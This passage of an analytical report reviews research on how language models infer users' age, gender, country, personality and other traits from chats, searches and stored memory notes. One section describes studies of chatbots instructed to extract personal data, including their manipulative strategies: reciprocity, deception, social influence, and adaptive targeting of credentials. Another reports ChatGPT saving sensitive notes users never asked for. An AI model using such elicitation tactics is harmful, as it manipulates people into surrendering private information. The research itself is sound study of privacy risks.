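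The late median for age may have more to do with unsteady guesses than with late clues. Accuracy on age was 52% with the first 60% of the history, 43% with 65%, and 53% with 70%. At least 102 people got a wrong guess at 65% and a right one at 70%, so none of them could have a stable point before 70%, which is exactly where the median falls. Users' ages did not become harder to guess for just one step, so one bad round of guesses probably raised the median.

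### Who the model misreads

The model misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for another 14. It misclassified only 56 of the 697 men as women. Given users' full histories, it placed none of the 59 who were 45 or over in that age group. It correctly identified the country of 95% of Indians, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis.

The model placed many of the misplaced users in the United States or the United Kingdom, assigning 113 people to those two countries in total. About 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis were assigned the wrong country, so at least 27 of them must have been placed elsewhere. These counts contradict Zaman and Garimella's statement at one point that the model assigned a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis to the United States or the United Kingdom. The precision for India implies that the model wrongly placed nearly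 60 people there, probably including many Pakistanis.

To find out why the model made these errors, the researchers examined the reasoning behind 600 guesses, 200 for each attribute. Four stereotypes kept coming up:

- Users who asked about programming, Linux or finance were men.
- Users with advanced technical skills lived in the West.
- Users who wrote fluent English, without local words or currency, were American.
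- Users with contemporary interests were young.

The last of these led to errors about people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software, for example. A second researcher checked 60 of the explanations and agreed with the first on 92% of them. The explanations fit the errors, but a language model's stated reasons don't always match what produced its answer. Changing only the topic of a chat history would be a stronger test.

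Even an unbiased listener would make some of these mistakes. About 94% of the group was under 45, so a listener who had weak evidence and had to name a single bracket should hardly ever choose "45+". Similarly, two-thirds of the users were men, so a listener with weak evidence about gender would usually guess that a user was a man. The model gave only single labels, not probabilities, so we can't tell whether it assigned a particular user a 30% chance of being 45 or older or almost none.

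The country errors are harder to excuse in this way, since the group contained no Americans. But the model didn't have this information, and many people who write to ChatGPT in fluent English about software are American, so the guess may be a reasonable prior applied to the wrong population. The error still affects users, such as a developer in Lahore whose assistant keeps quoting prices in dollars.

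Reading more messages did not always improve the model's accuracy. It correctly placed 94% of the Brazilians after reading a quarter of each history but only 81% after reading all of it, while its accuracy rose for each of the other three countries. Portuguese should have made the Brazilians easy to identify early. Perhaps their later messages contained more English or more technical work, and the model gave these too much weight, but the published figures don't show what changed.

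### What the filter may have left behind

Zaman and Garimella deliberately used the same model as filter and guesser, reasoning that the guesser then couldn't exploit disclosures that only a more capable model would detect. This addresses one objection, but the filter judged whether a message declared something, while the guesser could combine clues from hundreds of messages. Any disclosures the filter missed would also remain in the text for the guesser to use.

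The filter also covered only the user's age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, not their job or where they lived. Someone asking about rents in Lagos declares none of these facts, but the question strongly hints at their country. The paper is inconsistent about whether a separate program removed place names before the guessing. Its introduction says it did, but its methods section says the program's output was used to measure disclosure, not to exclude users. If the place names stayed in, part of the 0.86 for country comes from them, and the result is weaker evidence that subtle traces of style reveal a user's country.

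Despite these caveats, removing explicit self-descriptions does not make a log safe. The model still recovered the user's country from the remaining text, whatever mixture of place names, language and style it relied on. The section on protections covers how to do better than redaction.

### Compared with searches and videos

Search engines and video sites have collected personal histories for much longer than chatbots have. For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, and gave each type of data to the same model. The table shows weighted F1.

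| Source | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Some of these differences make sense, since people type the names of prayers and rituals into YouTube, which is strong evidence of religion, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT to improve an essay shows how they write and argue. Income is hard to infer from any source, because rich people also search for bus routes and students look up expensive courses they can't afford.

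The gender scores are too close for their ranking to mean much. Only 38 of the 212 participants were women, and the model correctly identified about 23 of them from Google searches and 20 from ChatGPT histories. The scores of around 0.9 are also high partly because 82% of the participants were men. Always answering "male" would score 0.74 in this group, compared with 0.52 in the main group, so the higher score on ChatGPT histories (0.88, compared with 0.76 in the main group) doesn't show that gender is easier to infer from Indians' messages.

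The other four attributes have no baselines. If four in five participants were Hindu, roughly the national share, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71 for religion, the same as the score from ChatGPT histories. Whether those histories revealed anything about religion therefore depends on the actual share of Hindu participants. Voting preference had three options: the ruling party, the main opposition or another party. It scored lowest of the six attributes for every source except Google searches, where age scored slightly lower.

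None of the four sources led to a correct age prediction for any of the 18 participants over 45. This suggests the problem was the model or the shortage of older participants, since at least some of their chats, searches or videos probably contained clues to their age.

Zaman and Garimella also compare how much of each history was needed for a stable correct guess. For gender, it took 7% of a YouTube search history on average and 12% of a ChatGPT history. These percentages can't show which source reveals gender sooner, because 7% of a person's searches may be far more text, or far less, than 12% of their chats. The averages also don't fit well with the main test. For age, the ChatGPT figure is 16% in this smaller group and 54% in the full one, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

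### How much people say outright

Before removing anything, Zaman and Garimella had the model check all 1,242,109 donated messages for personal information, and it flagged 34.5% of them. The categories came from Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey's *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), which lists twenty kinds of personal data. Job and education made up 25% of the flagged messages, lifestyle and habits 19%, and mental state, personality or mood 12%. Only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender.

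Much of the 34.5% isn't strictly disclosure. Under the labelling rule, the model had to assume that users were asking about their own lives unless they clearly indicated otherwise. This makes sense for a message such as "Idk i don't feel like i have that much money", but it would also count a question asked for a friend as information about the user. The model did make some exceptions, such as for a riddle in which the speaker claims to be a bird, a fruit and a person.

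Users revealed personal information at a similar rate in both halves of their histories, with an average of 52% of a person's flagged messages falling in the first half. The median user's first flagged message came 14% of the way through. That is surprisingly late if a third of messages contain personal information, since someone with 1,000 messages would then normally reveal something within the first few. Heavy users may account for most of the flagged messages, or the median user may have a short history, in which 14% is only a few messages.

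*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of real chats, reports quite different rates, with personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. More than half of conversations about mental health contained some, and people also revealed more when they treated ChatGPT as a companion. If each turn had an independent 22% chance of containing personal data, 39% of two-turn conversations would contain some. The reported 35% across all conversations suggests that personal data clusters in certain conversations, which matters to a listener who sees only a few of them.

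Mireshghallah and colleagues found a much higher rate in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. A detector flagged identifiers in more than 70% of the queries they examined. Most were names of people or organisations, though many may have been fictional, since people often used WildChat to write stories. The service also required no account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

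It is unsafe to compare rates across these studies, because they counted different units, used different definitions and drew on different users. For health, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reported explicit personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. In WildChat, 4.1% of conversations were about health care, and in Zaman and Garimella's data, physical or mental health was the main category for 1.8% of messages. The fivefold difference between the first two rates therefore doesn't show that people became more open about their health.

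*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found that users regularly gave their age, gender or occupation to put a health or fitness question in context. For example, someone asking about knee pain has good reason to mention that they are 58 and work as a roofer. Filtering out such details would also remove information the assistant needs to give a useful answer.

Researchers sometimes use simulated conversations to avoid handling real ones, but the two can reveal different kinds of information. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) counted a similar number of attributes in each, averaging 9.11 per real conversation and 9.03 per simulated one. But the simulated patients revealed their level of depression, distress and mental health conditions two to three times as often as the real ones, who were more likely to let slip facts about family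 or work. A test based only on the simulations would therefore miss many of the incidental clues that attribute inference depends on.

### Personality

Personality is harder to infer than country because a request such as asking for directions doesn't establish whether someone is conscientious. Cögendez and colleagues collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, who also took a standard test of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). The researchers then trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, to place users at one of three levels on each trait.

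The models beat chance in several cases but not all. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, their accuracy in predicting extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, they were right about 48% of the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives the highest accuracy as 61%. A 44% relative gain would reach that level only from a baseline of about 42%.

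News reports differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability, with conscientiousness the hardest, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism. Both lists include emotional stability, since neuroticism is its opposite. The remaining difference could come from confusing accuracy with gain over the baseline. If most people score in the middle for agreeableness, a model can often be right about it without learning much.

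The kind of conversation mattered as well as the trait. RBC-Ukraine reports that talk about religion helped to reveal conscientiousness. This would fit a trait that is hard to infer in general but shows up in particular settings. With five traits and many topics, though, some combinations will do well by luck, and the best result will tend to be weaker in a new group of people. Longer chat histories also gave better results.

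Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Here too, the models had only limited success at matching the participants' own personality test scores, even though such interviews should reveal more than requests for help with a spreadsheet.

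*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.22 between inferred and tested traits in fairly natural chat, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Comparing this correlation with an accuracy of 61% can't show which method works better, because accuracy depends on where the researchers set the cutoffs between low, medium and high, and on how many people fall into each group.

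Results for age and gender are just as hard to compare across studies. In a single pass, Khan and colleagues' GPT-4o setup got 92% of Reddit users' ages and sexes right, while Llama got 52% for age and 76% for gender on ChatGPT histories. Reddit comments may reveal more than chats do, but the Reddit study also used a different model and accepted any age range that included the true age. To measure how much the setting matters, researchers would have to give the same model Reddit comments and chats from the same people, as Zaman and Garimella did with searches and videos.

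## When the listener asks questions

In the examples so far, the speaker chose the topics and the listener waited for useful information. A listener who can ask questions can steer the conversation towards a useful topic, instead of waiting through fifty messages about television and dinner for the one about a hospital ward. But the listener has to decide what to ask, and the speaker has to be willing to answer.

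### What a question is worth

Nobody knows in advance how someone will answer, so a listener has to judge a question by all its possible answers. For each answer, they work out how uncertain they would be after hearing it. They average these uncertainties, giving more weight to likelier answers, and subtract the result from their current uncertainty. The difference is the question's expected information gain:

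expected information gain = H(A) − Σ P(answer) × H(A | answer)

The gain from a question is the mutual information between the answer and the attribute, as *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) points out, so it can't exceed the listener's current uncertainty about the attribute.

The four equally likely jobs from the evening chat leave the listener with 2 bits of uncertainty. The table compares two questions, using invented figures for how often people in each job would say yes.

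| Question | Nurse | Baker | Warehouse worker | Security guard | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you wash your hands a lot at work? | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Have you ever cried at work? | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.05 bits |

A "yes" to the hand-washing question puts nurse and baker at 47.5% each and the other two jobs at 2.5% each, which reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.29. A "no" swaps the probabilities of the two pairs, so either answer gains 0.71 bits. A "yes" to the crying question raises nurse to 40% and leaves 1.92 bits of uncertainty, while a "no" lowers nurse to 16% and leaves 1.97 bits. The average is 1.95 bits, so the question gains only 0.05 bits on average.

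A question's value depends on which attribute the listener wants to infer. Asking about crying, though intimate, is a poor way to find out someone's job, but it might be an excellent way to find out whether they are unhappy there.

A yes-or-no question yields the most information when it splits the probability evenly, provided every possible value of the attribute has a definite answer, as *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes. "Are you a nurse?" separates one job from the other three, so even a truthful answer yields only 0.81 bits on average. The hand-washing question yields nearly nine-tenths as much without mentioning jobs.

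These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. If half the people decline to answer, and declining has nothing to do with their job, the gain halves. The next section covers refusals that are themselves a clue. Lies reduce the gain more than refusals do. If a fifth of people give the opposite of their true answer and the listener can't tell which ones, the gain from the hand-washing question falls from 0.71 to 0.22 bits. If the same fifth declined instead, the gain would be 0.57 bits.

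A listener can therefore learn more by asking a better question or by making people more willing to answer honestly. Experiments often change both at once.

### A chatbot that looks for revealing questions

Zemlyanskiy and Sha (2018), in *Aiming to Know You Better Perhaps Makes Me a More Engaging Dialogue Partner*, built a chatbot that chose its messages by expected information gain. They described a person by a short set of facts, such as "I play piano", which the chatbot had to pick out from a longer list. Their "discovery score" is the drop in the chatbot's uncertainty over the whole conversation:

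discovery score = H(F) − H(F | hₙ)

Here F is the person's set of facts and hₙ is the conversation after n turns. After each reply, the chatbot updates its belief in every possible set:

P(F | hₙ) ≈ P(F | hₙ₋₁) × [Σ P(tₙ | sₙ, f) for f in F] / [Σ P(tₙ | sₙ, f) for f in the full list]

The chatbot's message is sₙ, the person's reply is tₙ, and f is a single fact. The fraction measures how much of the explanation for the reply comes from the facts in the set F. If someone says they play the piano from time to time, the fraction is close to 1 for sets that include "I play piano" and close to 0 for the rest. The chatbot then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

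In the main test, the chatbot was told that three facts from a list of 30 applied to the person. That allows 4,060 combinations, or about 12 bits of uncertainty. Confirming one of the three facts leaves 406 combinations, which reduces the uncertainty by 3.3 bits.

Before each turn, the chatbot wrote 100 candidate messages. It used a second chatbot to simulate ten replies the person might give to each one, then sent the message with the highest expected score. Around 200 paid workers, each playing an assigned character, chatted with versions of the system and rated how engaging it was from 1 to 5. Choosing messages this way raised the average rating for all three underlying models, in the best case from 3.73 to 4.27.

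The evidence that discovery itself made the conversations engaging is weaker. The average discovery score rose from 2.6 in conversations rated 1 to 3.2 in those rated 5, but this difference is small compared with the variation within each rating. Zemlyanskiy and Sha saw no obvious link between the ratings and the number of questions the chatbot asked. Yet the share of questions also rose, from 38% in the lowest-rated conversations to 56% in the highest-rated, so people may simply have liked being asked about themselves.

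The system also assumed that each reply depends only on the message just before it. In one sample conversation, it asked about hobbies, got an answer about the piano, and asked about hobbies again. The workers were playing characters, not revealing facts about themselves, so the test couldn't measure reluctance to share personal information.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, applied the idea to language models. During training, their model receives a bonus whenever a turn improves its belief about what type of user it is talking to. In simulated lessons and conversations about exercise, it learned more about the users and adapted to them better than a model trained without the bonus. They cite a theorem that a bonus based on the change in belief leaves the best overall strategy unchanged, so in theory it speeds up learning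 without making it worthwhile to pry for its own sake. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that ordinary assistants seldom ask out of curiosity, though users tend to give richer replies when they do.

### Questions that people expect to be revealing

People have firm views on which questions help them get to know someone. In *How do we get to know someone?*, Brockbank, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2025) had 185 people rate questions from a bank of 235, ranging from small talk to highly personal ones. Each person rated ten questions on nine scales, including how deep, personal and informative they were.

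The nine ratings nearly always rose and fell together. A single dimension, which the researchers call interpersonal depth, accounted for 83% of the variation between questions. Raters treated "personal" and "informative" as almost the same quality, although the crying question shows that the two can differ. A second dimension separated them but accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

To test whether deep questions reveal more about a person than small talk does, the researchers had another 188 people write answers to three deep questions and three small-talk questions. The participants also rated themselves on 60 scales, 44 of them from a standard Big Five personality questionnaire. GPT-4o then predicted these self-ratings from the answers.

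Its predictions were typically off by 28 points on a 100-point scale (root-mean-square error). When the researchers compared the predictions with other people's ratings instead, the error rose to 32, so the answers revealed something about the individual. The error was 28.6 with only the deep answers and 29.6 with only the small talk. Deep questions were better, but by far less than the ratings of those questions would suggest.

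The small gap may partly reflect the rules of the experiment. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on every question, so small talk could turn personal. One person, writing about a favourite pair of shoes, said that suede ankle boots made them feel like a poet. Answers to deep questions were about 16% longer, so some of their advantage may come from the extra text.

### Getting acquainted in ten minutes

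The follow-up study, *Asking the right questions?* (Brockbank, Dee and colleagues, 2026), paired 558 strangers for ten-minute text chats. Of the 279 pairs, 76 were told only to get to know each other. The other 203 took turns choosing questions from a list of either deep questions or small talk. Everyone filled in the 44-item personality questionnaire about themselves before the chat, then filled it in again afterwards as they thought their partner would.

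For comparison, 50 people who had no partner guessed how a typical person would answer. The last row of the table gives the estimated probability that the conversation led to better predictions than these guesses.

| | Free chat | Small talk | Deep questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages | 28.8 | 19.4 | 17.4 |
| Average number of words | 288 | 242 | 255 |
| Typical error, out of 100 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
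| Probability of beating a typical guess | 98% | 67% | 31% |

Deep questions didn't make people's judgements more accurate, and only free chat clearly beat guessing. No individual question stood out either. The most helpful question was small talk for four of the five traits and the least helpful was deep for all five, but the differences were so small that this may be chance.

The overall averages combine opposite effects on different traits. Compared with guessing typical answers, conversation reduced the error by 7 points for agreeableness and by 3 each for openness and conscientiousness, but increased it by 13 points for neuroticism, to 47. People underestimated their partner's neuroticism by about 9 points on average and overestimated their extraversion by about 10, as one would expect if strangers try to seem calm and sociable. But the average underestimate explains only about 3% of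 the squared error for neuroticism. Most of that error came from guesses that were far too high for some partners and far too low for others.

Neither participants' confidence in their predictions nor their sense of having got to know their partner reliably tracked their accuracy.

The number of messages the partner sent predicted the error better. Across all the chats, doubling that number went with an error about 1.7 points lower. Free chats had about 1.7 times as many messages as chats with deep questions, which by that estimate would lower the error by 1.2 points. The actual difference was 0.9, so the number of messages could account for all of it. But this is a correlation, and talkative people may be easier to read for other reasons. The researchers also ran the free chats as a separate study, so they didn't randomly assign people to free chat or the question lists.

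The listener changed between the two studies, from GPT-4o to another participant, so comparing them doesn't show whether strangers' answers to deep questions contained less information or the human partners missed it. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that ten minutes may be too short to build the trust people need to answer deep questions fully. Giving the chat transcripts to GPT-4o would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

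### Chatbots instructed to draw out personal data

A chatbot's owner can simply instruct it to collect personal information. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how well this works on 502 people, who at first knew only that the study concerned their experience of using a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three language models with four styles:

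- **Benign:** an ordinary chatbot with no instruction to collect anything.
- **Direct:** asks openly for personal data.
- **User-benefit:** helps with the user's request first, then asks.
- **Reciprocal:** also helps first, but adds sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences.

A program counted the personal details in each conversation, and a questionnaire asked participants about privacy, trust and whether their answers had been true.

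| Style | Personal data collected | Perceived privacy risk | People caught giving false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as much as direct | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Between benign and direct | Low | 4 |

The last column comes from a check against the records of Prolific, the site that recruited the participants. Zhan and colleagues sampled 70 people who admitted giving false information and 70 who said they had been truthful. In the first group, they could check the answers of 41 people, and 40 had given false information. In the second, they could check 20, and 17 had told the truth. The column doesn't give a rate of lying for each style, because the check couldn't catch people who revealed no checkable details. But in the questionnaire, too, more people reported giving false or incomplete answers to the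 direct and user-benefit chatbots.

The count of personal details includes false ones, so it overstates the direct style's lead. As the hand-washing example showed, a few undetected lies can deprive a listener of more information than the same number of refusals. The reciprocal chatbot may therefore have gained more real information from fewer answers, but Zhan and colleagues didn't count the true details separately.

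Some evasive answers still revealed a lot. One participant would say only that they were between 21 and 25, which withheld their exact age but gave a listener who wanted only an age bracket nearly everything they needed.

Participants showed discomfort with the questions in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbots and a fifth of those with the user-benefit ones. One wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found the chatbots' stories inauthentic. The largest language model collected the most data, but it often asked several questions at once, and its users were more likely to say it asked for too much.

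Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 new participants an optional form that promised a more personalised chat if they filled it in. Only 12 entered anything, and all three who completed every field gave false information. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. However, the form had a visible button for continuing without answering, whereas chatbot users had to work out how to refuse a question.

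### Going after one kind of information

A listener who wants to learn a particular attribute gains little from many unrelated details. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that tried to obtain one chosen type of information, such as financial or medical details, without arousing suspicion. The 84 participants, recruited through Chinese WeChat groups and mostly students, each held nine conversations about study, work and everyday life.

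The researchers compared four types of strategy, which they call facilitation, confrontation, social influence and deception. Two other versions of the chatbot switched between these strategies, one at random and the other based on its estimate of how willing and able the user was to disclose. The baseline chatbot used none of the four strategies, but it also sought personal data and tried to be unobtrusive, so it was not an ordinary assistant like Zhan and colleagues' benign chatbot.

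The adaptive version did best, getting at least one item of the type it sought in 73% of conversations, compared with 46% to 63% for the four fixed strategies. The size of the improvement over the baseline is unclear because the paper gives the baseline's success rate as 20% in one comparison and 33% in another. The headline claim of a 205% increase is based on the lower figure. Each group also had only about six people, because seven versions of the chatbot were each tested with and without a target.

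Targeting a specific kind of information made the most difference when people seldom volunteer it. Chatbots seeking login details and similar credentials got some in 44% of conversations, while chatbots with no particular target got none. People revealed details of their everyday habits in at least three-quarters of conversations, whatever the chatbot's target.

Zhang and colleagues didn't verify the answers, though participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. They also didn't ask about perceived privacy risk the way Zhan and colleagues did. They measured trust, usability, effort and negative attitudes, and found that users trusted the adaptive chatbot at least as much as the baseline, and more when it had no particular target. Several participants assumed that the chatbot needed the information to help them, and one found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed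 so enthusiastic.

### A better question or a friendlier listener

Social influence seemed to get people talking without steering them, but the figures behind this are inconsistent. In conversations with a target, it produced the most disclosures of any strategy, 3.7 per conversation, but only 0.3 were of the targeted type. The adaptive version produced 3.2, of which 1.0 were of the targeted type. However, social influence also reportedly obtained at least one targeted disclosure in 54% of conversations, which would require an average of at least 0.54.

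Zhan and colleagues' user-benefit and reciprocal chatbots offer a better comparison. Both helped with the user's request before asking for data, and they asked about equally often. The reciprocal chatbot, which was warmer, received fewer details but also fewer apparent lies, which suggests that tone affects honesty more than it affects how much people disclose. But participants also said the reciprocal chatbot's follow-up questions were more relevant to the conversation, so tone was not the only difference. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to ask identical questions in different tones and check the answers against known facts.

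Research on reciprocal self-disclosure suggests that tone matters. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies finding that people tend to match the intimacy of what their partner tells them, and that disclosure and liking reinforce each other. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites experiments in which people also revealed more about themselves after a computer or chatbot had disclosed something first. The benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and appropriate, which may be why some of Zhan and colleagues' participants disliked the stories their chatbot told.

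*Bowling with ChatGPT* found disclosure in more than 35% of turns in companion chats, compared with 18–20% when people wanted an adviser or assistant. This difference may arise because people looking for company bring up more personal subjects, so logs of real conversations can't show how much of the effect is due to tone.

A chatbot's manner can also change depending on what the user has disclosed. In simulated conversations, Kwok and colleagues compared language models' replies to equally personal messages that followed different histories. The models accepted or challenged the user's view more or less readily depending on how much the user had already disclosed, and the difference often lasted for several turns after the conversation returned to lighter subjects.

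## When the listener remembers

An assistant can get people to reveal more about themselves just by remembering what they told it last week, even without instructions to collect personal data. Persistent memory usually works by having a language model write short notes about the user during or after a conversation, for instance that they work rotating shifts. The service stores these notes and, when the user returns, adds some or all of them to the text the model reads before replying.

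Services can add a summary to their notes after each session and leave the earlier summaries unchanged, revise individual facts as new ones arrive, or store everything and retrieve only what resembles the current message.

The notes also save work for anyone who later wants to learn about the user. A good summary of a nurse's chats, for example, keeps the remark about the ward and drops those about television and dinner.

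### What ChatGPT had written down

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM Web Conference, examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about real people. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and western Europe, who requested copies of their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. ChatGPT had saved at least one note about 65 of the 80.

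Users had asked ChatGPT for very few of the notes. Only 84 of them (4%) followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". A keyword search can miss requests phrased in other ways, but in a larger audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella had GPT-5 label 12,112 notes about 766 users, and it found signs of a request in only 0.6% of them.

| Content, as labelled by GPT-4o | Share of the 2,050 notes | Share of the 65 users with at least one such note |
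|---|---|---|
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

Most of the psychological notes are less intrusive than that label suggests. GPT-4o checked the notes for seven kinds of mental state, and 73% of those it identified as psychological contained a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. A note that someone prefers short answers could therefore count as psychological. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological notes, or about 7% of all notes. One of the more revealing notes described a user's fear of failure when making big career decisions.

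The special-category notes are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's guidance in January 2026 was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive details without being asked. The 7% amounts to about 144 notes, most of them about health. Users requested only 84 notes of any kind, so if the labels are right, ChatGPT saved at least 60 of the sensitive ones without being asked. But in a sample of 100 notes, GPT-4o's labels for personal and special-category data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

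Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes are grounded in the user's own words. This figure is the average share of a note's words that appear in the user's history, including earlier notes. A long history contains most common words, so even a false note would score fairly well. The overlap was 47% when notes were compared with only the message that triggered them.

In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o judged that 77% of the notes repeated or paraphrased something the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some of the unsupported notes probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. So ChatGPT mostly noted what users had told it, but it also made some inferences. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not certain.

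In conversations where ChatGPT saved any notes, it did so after about one in eleven messages. To find out what it would store if it saved a note after every message, the researchers had open models imitate its note-taking. The share of notes with sensitive content rose only from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but there would be about eleven times as many notes.

The same researchers built a tool that suggests less personal wording before the user sends a message. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated nearly all the new wordings as less revealing. But cannabis users presumably ask the general question more often than other people, so it still has a likelihood ratio above 1.

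ChatGPT's notes can also describe people who have never used it. Garimella found that 5.8% of notes contained identifying information about someone other than the user, such as children's ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. More than a quarter of users had such notes. GPT-5 also rated how easily each of the 577 users with at least three notes could be identified, and put 83% at medium risk and 2.3% at high risk. Garimella calls the audit a first pass and warns that some results may be wrong, so those ratings are only a rough guide. About 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

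### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

Both studies counted the kind of notes that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an update in April 2025 let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as its saved notes. In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a background process that combines many conversations and keeps revising the result. It is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to a past trip once July is over. Outdated notes were the main weakness of the running summaries in *StreamProfileBench*.

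Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT's new memory system remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may leave out details ChatGPT can still use. Counting only saved notes today would therefore miss part of its memory. OpenAI also warns there that memory can include sensitive information if the user shares it.

To make ChatGPT forget a fact, a user has to delete both the saved note and the chat it came from, because deleting the chat does not delete the note. The user also has to remove any file or connected app that contains the same fact. The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the source in place.

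### The same users with memory on and off

Donated notes can't show whether memory changes what people go on to say, because nobody knows what the same person would have told an assistant without memory. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin simulated both situations. They created 300 users, each with 24 attributes, such as age, occupation, health insurance and number of vehicles, copied from one respondent to a 2024 US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who brought the same 80 requests to an assistant with memory and to one without. Each request opened a new session of up to ten turns. Four models played the assistant, and none was told to seek or avoid personal information.

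After each session, the assistant's model wrote a summary and added it to a record. The assistant read the earlier summaries before the next session only if memory was on, but the model kept the record either way. Every five sessions, the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Because it had a full record in both cases, any difference in how well it guessed came from the conversations themselves.

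The researchers measured leakage as the share of correct guesses, with a lower weight for attributes that largely repeat one another, such as personal and household income:

weight of an attribute ∝ 1 / (1 + its total overlap with the other attributes)

The overlap between two attributes is their mutual information, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If two attributes always went together and were independent of the rest, each would get half the weight of an attribute independent of all the others. An answer of "undetermined" counted as wrong.

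The table shows leakage after 80 sessions. In the last two columns, a stronger model read the same records.

| Assistant | Memory on | Memory off | Memory on, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessing | Memory off, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% | 70% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% | 64% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 60% | 55% | 67% | 60% |

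Memory raised the share of attributes guessed correctly by 5 to 8 percentage points when the assistant's own model did the guessing. Giving the records to Gemini made about as much difference. Most of the leakage happened without memory: about half the attributes could be guessed from the records of an assistant that started every session afresh. The experiment measures the effect of consulting the record during a conversation, not the effect of keeping one. If a service kept no record, the model would have nothing to guess from.

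The gap also took time to appear. With memory on, users had less to explain, so sessions were shorter and the record grew more slowly. Early on, the assistants with memory sometimes leaked less than those without, and for Qwen this could last about half of the 80 sessions.

### How a clue becomes a stated fact

The extra leakage comes from a loop in which the assistant uses what it has stored and the user's reply reveals more. Suppose the nurse from the evening chat mentions changing shifts, and the assistant stores this in its summary. Two weeks later, the nurse asks for a running plan, and the assistant suggests resting on the mornings after a night shift. "Perfect, though the ward has me on days until March", the nurse replies. The next summary records that the user works shifts on a hospital ward. If the nurse had only said thanks, the summary might still have recorded the night shifts,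 because the nurse hadn't corrected the assistant. One of the simulated conversations went the same way, from a mention of changing shifts to a confirmation that added a new detail.

The assistant's advice about rest is a presupposition. The assistant never states that the user works nights, but the advice only suits someone who does. The researchers count presuppositions, outright statements and requests for confirmation as "mentions" of an attribute.

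To see where memory made a difference, they counted the user messages that gave an attribute's exact value rather than a range or a clue.

| Messages giving an exact value | Memory on | Memory off |
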